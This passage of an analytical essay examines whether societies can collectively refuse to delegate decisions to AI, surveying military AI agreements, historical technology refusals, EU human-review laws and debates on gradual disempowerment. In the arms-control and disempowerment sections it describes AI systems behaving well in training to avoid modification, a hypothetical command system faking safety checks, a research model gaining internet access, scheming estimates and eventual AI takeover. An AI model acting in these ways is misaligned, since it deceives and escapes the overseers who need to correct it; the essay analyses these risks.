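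Bessent's wording is open to interpretation. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI", short for superintelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI. A ban limited to major actions might still let a drone choose and kill a single soldier. The broader promise that a human is always involved could mean that an officer approves every shot, or only that she launches the drones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

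AsiaOne and Faisal also both base their descriptions of the agreement on Bessent's interview, so their reports can't show how China understands the promise.

Bessent described the agreement as separate from the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. In a war, the agreement and the competition would be hard to keep separate, because a side that takes people out of a decision may be able to act faster. Geo News notes that several militaries are already working towards autonomous machines on the battlefield.

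### Can rivals check each other?

Earlier arms treaties worked partly because inspectors could measure weapons. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. They have no comparable instrument for checking whether an AI system will wait for a human order. Researchers are developing methods to examine the inner workings of AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

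Delegation is especially hard to inspect because it can depend on a software setting. A drone that needs human approval to fire may look the same as one that doesn't, and its owner could switch modes after the inspectors leave. The drone's behaviour would sometimes reveal the setting. If it keeps picking new targets after an enemy jams its radio link, no person is approving its shots. But rivals would usually see this only once they were at war, when a treaty may no longer restrain either of them.

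The closest precedent may be the ban on biological weapons. The countries that joined it have never agreed on formal inspections, despite decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most biological research. They expect military AI to be even harder to inspect, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

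They propose that states work out which parts of their military AI systems outsiders can inspect, and they want research on monitoring the computing power that goes into those systems. Computing power can be measured, but they have yet to test their assumption that it closely tracks how dangerous a military system is. Limiting it would mainly restrict how capable the systems are, and a small, simple program could still fire a weapon without human approval.

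A state that intends to keep its promise faces a further difficulty, because AI systems can behave well in training to avoid modification and then act differently later. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless safety checks while secretly ignoring those checks. A government with such a system could not vouch for its own weapons, let alone convince a rival. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if states relied on models like those in the escalation experiments.

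Inspections may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit, and some critics argue that successful arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Political support for arms control is weak as well. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, even though warheads are much easier to count than software. Fujimoto and Benz therefore also discuss confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, two states could tell each other how they test autonomous weapons or set up a channel for explaining accidents.

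Such measures may be enough where each state already has its own reasons to keep people in charge. A government that fears a false alarm as much as an attack has little to gain by secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear missiles, so a promise not to do so could hold with little inspection. Rivals have much stronger reasons to cheat on a promise about drones or missile defence, where a few seconds can decide a battle. They could not reliably detect such cheating with the methods available in 2026, so a state that expects to fight a technologically equal enemy would take a serious risk if it held back because it trusted that enemy to do the same.

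## When have societies refused a profitable technology, and why did the refusal hold?

Rival armies struggle to check each other's promises, but many other groups have turned down technologies that could have made them richer. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research among the technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people think.

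### How large was the temptation?

We can learn about competitive pressure from these examples only if the refusers gave up a benefit they could have kept for themselves. AI Impacts, where Grace works, has looked for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and held back because it would have harmed others.

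AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the potential benefits in the three cases it has investigated. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Countries that held back nuclear power lost $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved $1–10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

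Most of that value would have gone to the public. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts says it can't tell whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its cases. Pfizer, for instance, might not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. A company can forgo a trillion dollars' worth of public benefit without losing customers to a rival. In the cases below, the important question is therefore how much a refuser lost, or stood to lose, when someone else went ahead.

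### Inherited gene editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Any children they have could inherit the changes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly permitted it. No worldwide treaty requires these bans. Grace finds it notable that countries hold back without any explicit agreement, since she thinks editing would make a country more competitive.

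Societies have given up little so far by refusing to edit human embryos. Couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing helps only the few whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A government that wanted cleverer or healthier citizens would have to wait twenty years for an economic return, and nobody knows how to produce such citizens reliably through editing. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of a society refusing a valuable technology, but has not investigated it.

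The ban on creating gene-edited babies would be hard to enforce if many people wanted to break it. He Jiankui's experiment became public because a journalist found his plans and he then announced the births himself. Since 2025, start-ups have raised money to study embryo editing, so the taboo may be harder to maintain once the technique is safe enough to sell.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

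European farmers gave up profits that their competitors were already earning from genetically modified crops. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) found that these crops raised farmers' profits by 68 percent on average, mostly through higher yields and lower spending on pesticides. The gains were larger in developing countries, so a typical European farm would probably have gained much less.

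The EU passed its main law on genetically modified organisms in 2001. It requires a risk assessment and authorisation for each crop. Since 2015, national governments have also been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so. Only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, is still grown commercially in the EU, mainly in Spain.

A French farmer who refuses genetically modified seed is at no disadvantage to a German farmer under the same ban. Farmers in Brazil and the United States are free to plant it, but subsidies protect European farms from their competition, and many European shoppers don't want modified food. The refusal has a large exception. Europe's livestock farmers still benefit from the technology that their neighbours were not allowed to grow, because they feed their animals on imported soya, most of it genetically modified.

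The EU has now loosened the rules for plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. The new regulation treats one category of these plants as equivalent to conventional varieties (ERA Portal Austria, *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems*, 2026). Plants with more complex changes will still need risk assessment, authorisation and labelling (European Commission, *New genomic techniques*), and member states can continue to refuse to grow them (IP Helpdesk, *Council adopts regulation new genomic techniques*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission will apply the old rules to both groups until 17 July 2028.

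Competition was one of the reasons for the change. ERA Portal Austria mentions a level playing field for European producers, and Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes a supporter who said farmers had long been calling for these tools. Gene editing also made the old refusal harder to enforce. It can produce a genetic change that might have arisen through ordinary breeding, and a laboratory then has no reliable way to prove which method produced it.

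### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the most famous example of a country giving up a decisive technology, but much of the story is wrong. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the English professor Noel Perrin claimed that the Japanese turned away from firearms for over two hundred years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this history's one instance of "successfully turning back the clock". The claim still appears in work on AI. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms. Dafoe gives a similar account, in which the shoguns paid gunsmiths not to make guns.

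Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 and the warrior class had only 200. After a large peasant uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639 because farmers needed them to keep boars and deer off their crops.

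People still had guns, but they largely gave up shooting each other. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and protesters who brought guns generally used them for signalling. Villages decided who could have a gun, and one man lost his because his neighbours thought he was selfish.

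Perrin was partly right about Japan. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres of production, made thousands of guns a year in the 1650s and far fewer by 1700. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) reports that the historian Alexander Astroth blames deliberate policy for the end of innovation. But control of production was also incomplete. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun making and then set up a hidden works in his own territory.

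Once Japan's civil wars ended, lords had much less to gain from better guns, and the Tokugawa shogunate could punish a lord who armed for war. Villagers could take their quarrels to court. Late in the Tokugawa period, landless outlaws acquired illegal guns and the controls weakened. Foreign warships then brought a rival that the shogunate could not control. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes firearms as a domesticated and common part of life throughout this period. Japan is therefore weak evidence that a society can give up a technology while its rivals exploit it, but fairly good evidence that people can own a technology for centuries and refuse particular uses of it. Refusing to delegate to AI would usually mean refusing particular uses in the same way.

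### Amish rules on technology

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, refuse some technologies that the competitors living around them use. Each congregation of a few dozen families has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year. Many congregations forbid cars, electricity from the public grid and tractors in the fields, but allow horse-drawn machinery, batteries and tools driven by compressed air. A family can't have a telephone in the house but can share one in a shed down the lane. Their usual worry is that a device will weaken the community, for example by making it easy to live without neighbours' help.

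An Amish farmer's neighbours follow the same church rules, so none of them can buy a tractor and take over his land. Members who persistently break the rules face excommunication and shunning, a severe penalty for someone whose whole family belongs to the church.

The Amish compete with outsiders who can use any technology they like, and they withstand this largely because they live cheaply. They don't buy cars or pay for college, their families supply much of the labour, and they help each other in emergencies. Needing less money widens their margin in the survival condition for a refusing firm. Their population has still grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000, and most children choose to join the church as adults.

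The Amish do adjust when an outside buyer insists. The sociologist Donald Kraybill's *The Riddle of Amish Culture* describes how dairies in Pennsylvania demanded that farmers store milk in refrigerated tanks. Church leaders accepted tanks cooled by diesel engines but would not allow Sunday collections. Expensive land has since pushed many Amish men out of farming into workshops and building crews, where customers expect to reach them quickly. Mobile phones are a particular problem because they are much easier to hide than tractors.

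The Amish also rely on outsiders who use the technologies that the Amish themselves refuse. They hire drivers and go to modern hospitals. A whole country could not copy this arrangement, because it would have no outsiders to provide these services.

### Automation on the US East Coast docks

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have refused full automation through their contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified a new agreement the following February. The agreement runs until September 2030 and keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce machinery that still needs people, subject to staffing rules.

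The agreement covers container ports from Maine to Texas, so a terminal in Savannah cannot win business from New York by removing its crane drivers. Union members work at every terminal and would notice an unmanned crane immediately. They could respond with a strike, which would close half the country's coastline to container ships.

The employers may have given up fairly little. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) estimated that automation had cut operating costs at ports by 15 to 35 percent but had lowered productivity by 7 to 15 percent, so the return on a very expensive investment was below the industry's norm. The International Transport Forum concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Better software could change that before the contract ends. Los Angeles and Long Beach, where dockworkers belong to a different union,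 already have automated terminals, but a shipper who used them to reach customers in New Jersey would have to pay to move the containers across the continent.

### The Hollywood writers' agreements

Screenwriters used the same method against AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, stopping film and television production for nearly five months, and 99 percent of voting members then approved the new contract, according to LPM's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023). Under the contract, AI cannot count as a writer. Studios also can't treat AI output as source material, so they can't use it to justify paying a writer the lower rate for an adaptation. They can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

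The contract is only a partial refusal of delegation, because it does not stop studios from experimenting with AI. But it protects writers' pay and credit when AI is involved, which removes much of what a studio could save by starting with a machine's draft.

The 2026 agreement keeps all of these protections and runs until May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, companies must now notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment, but writers cannot veto the license. Members approved the deal with 90.38 percent of the vote, according to the WGA (2026), which described a shrinking industry and runaway healthcare costs. Much of what the union won this time went into its health fund.

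Actors have a stricter rule on paper. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that under their 2026 contract, producers can use an AI performer only if it adds "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double. The union expects this wording, backed by arbitration, to limit AI performers to a handful of unusual cases, but producers will presumably interpret "value" more broadly.

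Both unions' contracts bind the major studios, which compete mainly with each other, but they don't bind online creators who make films with AI at home. Breaches are also harder to spot in a script than on a dock, because a page of dialogue doesn't show who drafted it. So far, studios have probably had little to gain from breaking the contracts, since they still need writers to make a script worth filming. The contracts have not yet been tested against an AI that can write successful films alone.

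### European rights to a human decision

European law gives individuals some power to refuse delegation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, people have a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law allows. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

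The rule applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Newer laws go further in particular industries. Since 20 November 2026, EU rules on consumer credit have entitled people to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. Another directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to decide whether a delivery or taxi platform suspends or closes a worker's account. The second directive is a full collective refusal because it bars automated systems from making the decision and applies to every platform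 in the EU.

The EU's AI Act is broader but less settled. It requires makers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee and override them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit scoring. It also proposed loosening the older data protection right. Both proposals were partly meant to reduce the burden on European companies. As with gene-edited crops, worries about competitiveness put pressure on a rule that does not bind rivals abroad.

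A right to human review also requires a reviewer who can assess a claim without the software. An official who has lost that skill can only confirm the software's decision. And because review happens only after the decision and on request, most decisions will stand as the machine made them.

### Guarantees of a human service

Other laws keep the human alternative available. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in 2024, which protects people who can't or won't pay digitally. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies and essential services insist on speaking to a person, and gave companies a year to comply. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have entitled customers to reach a human when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool.

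These laws all let companies use AI for customers who are happy with it, so they are easier to defend than a ban. They also address the situation of the eating-disorder charity's callers, who had lost the helpline whatever they preferred. Because every competitor has to pay for human staff, a company that keeps a good telephone service isn't at a disadvantage. The laws are weaker at ensuring quality, since a company can comply by putting two badly trained people at the end of a long queue, and a regulator will find poor service harder to prove than a lack of staff.

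### California's freeway ban on Waymo

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to take its driverless cars off the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Three entered one work zone on Highway 101, despite restrictions and fixes that followed earlier cases. Another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were trying to form a blockade. The department called this an imminent hazard. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return to the freeways.

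Waymo said nobody had been hurt and paused its freeway service elsewhere too. It had been using freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

The department's order to Waymo is a clear example of a government withdrawing a task from AI. The withdrawal was easy because nearly everyone on a Californian freeway still drives or can find someone who does. If most Californians had given up driving years earlier, the same order would have stranded them. The department also did not need to restrict Waymo's rivals, because the fault was Waymo's and the department controls permission to operate.

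The ban may also make roads less safe. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure isn't specific to freeway roadworks, where the regulator saw the danger. But AI Impacts points out that regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they have reason to be too cautious. That bias can lead them to refuse a technology they should allow, and to keep refusing it.

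### When developers hold back

AI companies have also shown restraint in 2026, but mostly in developing and releasing models. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

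The company also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay doesn't seem to have hurt it much. This is little evidence of whether a developer could hold back for two years while its rivals continued.

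On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A limit would not restrain companies if they could meet it while their models kept improving.

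Legislation could bind American developers whether or not they agreed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits thought to lead to it, and would pause advanced development, but it has not become law. The effect of such a law would depend heavily on which systems it covers. *Reason* magazine objects in the title of its report that this bill would criminalise today's AI.

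Verfassungsblog counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. This record offers some encouragement for halting AI development. But Verfassungsblog also notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, and that these features seem to be absent or weaker for AI.

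None of these measures gives people back the decisions they have delegated to AI. Even if every developer in the world paused development, a bank could delegate all its lending decisions to models already on sale. A pause could still help firms that refuse to delegate, because they can survive longer when their rivals' cost advantage grows slowly.

### What made refusals hold

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table gives a rough judgement of each. It also includes the shipping container, which American dockworkers failed to keep out.

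| Refusal | Rivals under one rule | Breaches visible | Gain from breaking ranks | Working alternative | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited gene editing | In most countries | Poorly | Small so far | Embryo testing | Governments |
| Modified crops in the EU | Inside the EU only | Yes, until gene editing | Moderate | Conventional seed | EU and national governments |
| Shooting people in Tokugawa Japan | Yes, until foreign fleets came | Usually | Small in peacetime | Courts and lords' protection | Shogunate, lords and villages |
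| Amish technology rules | Inside the church only | Tractors yes, phones no | Large for some farms | Horses, shared phones | Congregation |
| Fully automated ports | On the East and Gulf coasts | Yes | Doubtful | Crewed cranes | Union |
| AI as a screenwriter | At the major studios | Poorly | Small so far | Human writers | Union |
| Waymo on freeways | One company only | Yes | Small | Human drivers | State regulator |
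| Shipping containers | Partly | Yes | Enormous | Loading by hand | Union |

Few of the refusals meet every condition, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Countries can hardly detect a gene-edited baby, but few people have wanted one. The Amish can't bind outside competitors, but their low expenses and strong community let them bear the loss from refusing. The only conditions present every time are a working alternative and somebody with the power to enforce the rule, and both were also present in the case of containers.

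A refusal can also become easier to maintain because it keeps the technology from improving. According to AI Impacts, nuclear reactors were getting cheaper until about 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction and builders lost the chance to learn. Reactors stayed expensive, which gave countries less reason to build them. This works only if few others develop the technology, and a hospital or country that refuses AI won't stop it from improving elsewhere.

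Refusals of AI will often be hard to enforce because violations are hard to see. AI Impacts notes that people can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Delegation can be even harder to see, since it may just mean that an employee has stopped reading what she signs. Refusals are probably easiest to enforce where a named person has to take responsibility for a decision and can lose a licence for only pretending to do so.

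We should be careful about drawing general laws from eight cases, most chosen because people did refuse. Verfassungsblog also describes an opposite bias. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, so historians may miss many successful refusals.

Shipping containers are a useful test because the same dockworkers' union fought both containers and port automation. Marc Levinson tells the story in *The Box* (2006). In 1956, loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton, while loading the first container ship cost about 16 cents a ton. In the late 1950s, the union refused to handle containers for some companies in New York. It had strong control over the docks, nobody could move a container past it unnoticed, and crews still knew how to load by hand.

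The union soon accepted containers in exchange for payments from employers, and in the 1960s it won a guaranteed income for men who lost work. Later it tried to save some jobs with a rule that its members must unpack and repack certain containers bound for places within 50 miles of a port, but federal regulators struck this down in the 1980s. The union was strong enough to get its members a share of the gain, but not to make shippers give up a saving of 97 percent on loading.

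The gains most firms report from AI today are closer to those of an automated crane than to those of the shipping container. If AI ever cuts the cost of a service as much as the container cut the cost of loading, the workers who provide it may still be able to bargain for part of the savings. But to keep humans making the decisions, they would need a law that covered every competitor able to take their customers, and a public willing to keep paying the higher price.

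## Would losing the option to refuse disempower humanity?

The fifth premise of the case against control through choice is that if workers, firms and governments all fail to keep AI out of important decisions, people will lose their influence over what happens to them. This doesn't follow automatically, because people still influence many things they depend on.

Hardly anyone in a rich country can refuse electricity. A family that disconnected its house would lose its lights and fridge, and a country without electricity would be in chaos within days. Yet voters, customers and engineers still affect how the electricity system works. Regulators limit what suppliers may charge, many households can change supplier, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 without anyone having to give up electricity. A person facing a serious lawsuit also needs a lawyer, but she can dismiss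 a bad one or complain to the profession's regulator.

### What turns dependence into disempowerment

People can influence a system they can't do without in at least four ways. They can correct it, switch to another supplier, change its aims, or take a share of the profits and spend the money as they like. The table compares how these work for electricity with how they might fail for AI.

| What people can do | With electricity | How they could lose this with AI |
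|---|---|---|
| Correct it | Engineers find the fault and repair it | Nobody understands the work well enough to notice an error |
| Switch supplier | Many households can choose another company | Only one supplier is left, or competition makes them all behave alike |
| Change its aims | Parliament can require cleaner power | Politicians ask the same AI which changes are possible |
| Profit from its output | Owners and taxpayers receive the income | All the income goes into building more AI |

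Losing one of these kinds of influence is seldom a disaster. Most households can't switch to another water company, for instance, but a regulator can fine the one they have. Airline passengers can't correct a fault in the autopilot, but the manufacturer can. People become disempowered only if they lose most of these kinds of influence at once across much of society.

AI might make that more likely than electricity does. The grid only powers the regulator's office, whereas AI could advise the regulator, draft the law, write the news reports about it and manage the company the law applies to. If the AI systems in these roles shared a fault, people could lose several kinds of influence at once. Using systems from different developers would reduce this danger, provided they didn't all have the same fault.

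### Owning something more capable than yourself

In AI Impacts' argument from inferiority, people cede most decisions to more capable machines, and the resulting future is bad by human standards. The machines might be more capable because they think better, but the argument could also work if they were only faster or cheaper.

The main objection is that owning superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people. A delivery company's software may choose thousands of routes a day. The company's owner makes almost none of these decisions, yet she has more power than she would with a paper map, because the software is carrying out her plans. To judge who is in control, we therefore need to know who sets the goal and whether that person can tell if the software is achieving it, as well as who makes the decisions.

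The delivery company's owner can tell if the AI is doing badly, because customers complain when parcels don't arrive. It is harder to judge a system that runs the whole company and also writes the reports on how well the company is doing. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose someone to run it. Many people want the job, and a dishonest candidate can do as well in an interview as an honest one. The boy may therefore be unable to protect his interests, even though he owns the company.

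Cotra was describing people who try to train systems much smarter than themselves, but the comparison also applies to an owner who depends on such systems. It suggests that legal ownership is not enough for control. However, the boy's problem is mostly that he has no one to trust. Adults who inherit companies they don't understand can hire auditors and lawyers, and people could use some AI systems to check others. An owner who is less capable than her AI could still direct it if some of her advisers were honest and she could tell which.

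The last step of the argument from inferiority needs separate support. A future that humans don't control need not be bad if the systems in control care about people. Bales also points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control. But people who had given up control could not put things right if the systems turned out not to care.

### Could owners and politicians still step in?

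The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger discussed this question with Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Roger thought it was probably true that society serves people partly because it needs their work and thinking. He also expected AI to concentrate power dangerously. But he doubted that the process would leave no humans in control, provided that three conditions held:

- **Basic honesty.** AI systems don't lie outrageously or tamper with measurements, at least when their makers try to prevent it.
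- **No strong rights for AI.** Highly productive AI systems don't get human-like rights, especially to property, until people are fairly confident that the systems share human values.
- **No desperate global war.** No conflict makes it seem worth risking humanity's destruction in order to win.

Under these conditions, Roger argued, the owners of AI would know what it was doing and could put it to a different use. Politicians might not understand how a government's AI reached its decisions, but they would notice if the results were terrible and could replace it. AI might run companies, but human shareholders would still receive most of the profits. People without capital could do very badly, but some humans would be extremely rich and powerful.

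Roger asked what would have to go wrong for the rich to lose control as well. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. He also asked why, if a government were building gold statues to AI gods while its citizens starved, a politician couldn't win votes by promising to stop.

Roger was not certain that his conditions would hold. He put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme, or secretly work against its makers, at perhaps 20 percent. Even without scheming, he saw perhaps a 10 percent chance of outrageous lying or tampering that developers had made some effort to prevent. If that 10 percent applies to the remaining 80 percent of cases, the total chance of serious dishonesty is 28 percent. He also agreed that each condition would be hard to restore once lost. But he thought losing any of them would be catastrophic in many other ways too, so it may be better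 to protect them directly than to redesign society's institutions.

Douglas agreed that people could probably prevent outrageous lying, but he did not think that would be enough. Companies can do a lot of harm without lying, by pursuing profit ruthlessly or by presenting true facts in a misleading way. He also accepted that AI might have no formal rights, but he thought this condition would be the first to fail in practice, because he expected competition to push people into giving AI the power to make decisions. For example, an AI wouldn't need the right to own property if a person let it use their bank account and signed whatever it drafted.

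Douglas also said he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and he suspected that many chief executives did not understand most of what went on in their own firms. He wasn't sure whether AI would make companies easier to oversee or make them too large and fast for anyone to follow.

His main reply was that people can see a harm without being able to stop it. Suppose five banks use AI that persuades customers to take out loans they can't repay. All five chief executives see the harm and dislike it. If one switches her bank's system off, her customers borrow from the other four, and about as many people end up in debt. A government could stop all five banks, but Douglas noted that politicians already leave some harmful systems in place because of the incentives they face.

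The example explains how a harm can continue when everyone can see it. But it doesn't answer Roger's question about the shareholders, because the banks' owners profit from the loans and can spend the money. Roger replied that companies today mostly serve their shareholders' interests, which is why people are happy to buy shares. He also wondered why the world has become so prosperous if coordination is as difficult as the pessimists think.

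Shareholders could perhaps lose their purchasing power if companies that paid out profits grew more slowly than companies that reinvested everything. People might then own shares in enormous companies without ever receiving much money from them. But shareholders can usually sell their shares or vote to replace a board that never pays them. Competition would make owners powerless only if it also weakened those rights or made using them ruinous.

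Douglas explains better than Roger why bad outcomes can persist, and Roger gives good reasons to think some people would still control them. The two positions are closer than they seem. Douglas said he worries about gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes an AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. So people might first lose most of their influence to other people, and later lose the rest to AI systems that seize power.

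### From delegation to decisions nobody can contest

Roger assumes that politicians will remain able to replace a system that works badly. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that they could lose this ability. Sahoo imagines government around 2049, when AI systems allocate public resources and decide which problems get attention. These systems favour urgent, emotional issues over slow structural ones.

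In this account, institutions rely less on human deliberation because it seems too slow. An economist who studies long-term risks leaves because emergencies keep interrupting her work. Other analysts move permanently to crisis response. Each time an institution bypasses its own experts, it becomes less able to do without AI. Eventually too few people have the knowledge or standing to challenge what the AI decides. Institutions could train experts again, but training would compete for money with the latest crisis and with AI that already does the job.

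A system built around the values of 2026 might also keep following them in 2050, after people's moral views had changed. Sahoo argues that by then, the institutions that could have debated and updated those values would be too weak to do so. People would still vote and parliaments would still pass budgets, but neither would have much effect.

The evidence for this chain gets weaker as it goes on.

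| Link in the chain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Human judgement looks like a costly delay | Strong where fractions of a second matter, as in some share trading and missile defence |
| Institutions therefore delegate more | Limited: AI use is growing, but most firms that use it say people still check its work |
| Human ability fades | Mixed: an accounting firm lost an important skill within seven years, but a trial found no lasting loss among doctors |
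| People can no longer contest decisions | One partial example: the accountants couldn't list everything their old program did |
| The loss becomes irreversible | Only a numerical simulation |

The accounting firm doesn't fit the last step of the argument well, because its staff were able to relearn the work from outsiders. A government might have nobody to learn from if every other government had delegated the same work, but no country has been in that position.

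In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With a register for contesting AI decisions and a rule reserving some attention for high-impact problems, it takes 25 to 35 years. The order of events may be informative, but the dates depend on the rates at which institutions are assumed to lose and rebuild expertise. Nobody has measured those rates for a government that relies on advanced AI.

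The paper's remedies also make the outcome look less inevitable. They include constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work, a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, and limits on the use of corporate money in politics. These would be expensive and slow, but democracies already pay for slow procedures such as jury trials because speed is not all they value. A country would still have to keep these rules while its rivals did without them, so the remedies' success depends on whether collective refusal is possible.

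### Three different outcomes

Writers sometimes use "disempowerment" for situations that would be very different to live in. If AI systems ran most of a country's companies, ministries and military units, and nobody could switch them off without causing a famine, the country's people might be in any of three situations.

**Humans are dependent but in control.** After an election, the new government changes the AI systems' goals, and the systems pursue the new ones. People need AI as they need electricity, but ordinary citizens still have a say in how it is used.

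**A few humans are in control.** A president or the heads of a few companies can redirect the AI systems, but elections change nothing. Everyone else has little influence because the rulers don't need their work, taxes or military service.

**No humans are in control.** Even the president's orders have no effect, or the AI systems control what she sees so completely that they determine what she orders.

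Losing the option to refuse is compatible with all three. Roger expects something like the second if his conditions hold, while Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could end in the third. Bales also distinguishes between them. A dictator who used AI to rule the world would dominate everyone else, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation.

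This distinction would make little difference to most people. A farmer with no vote and no bargaining power may not care whether a dictator or a machine ignores her. The distinction matters more in the long run, because a dictator may have some concern for other people, can change his mind, and will eventually die. According to Bales, one safeguard against human extinction is that people who care about humanity's survival make many of the important decisions. That safeguard would be weak under a dictator and might disappear if no human had any influence.

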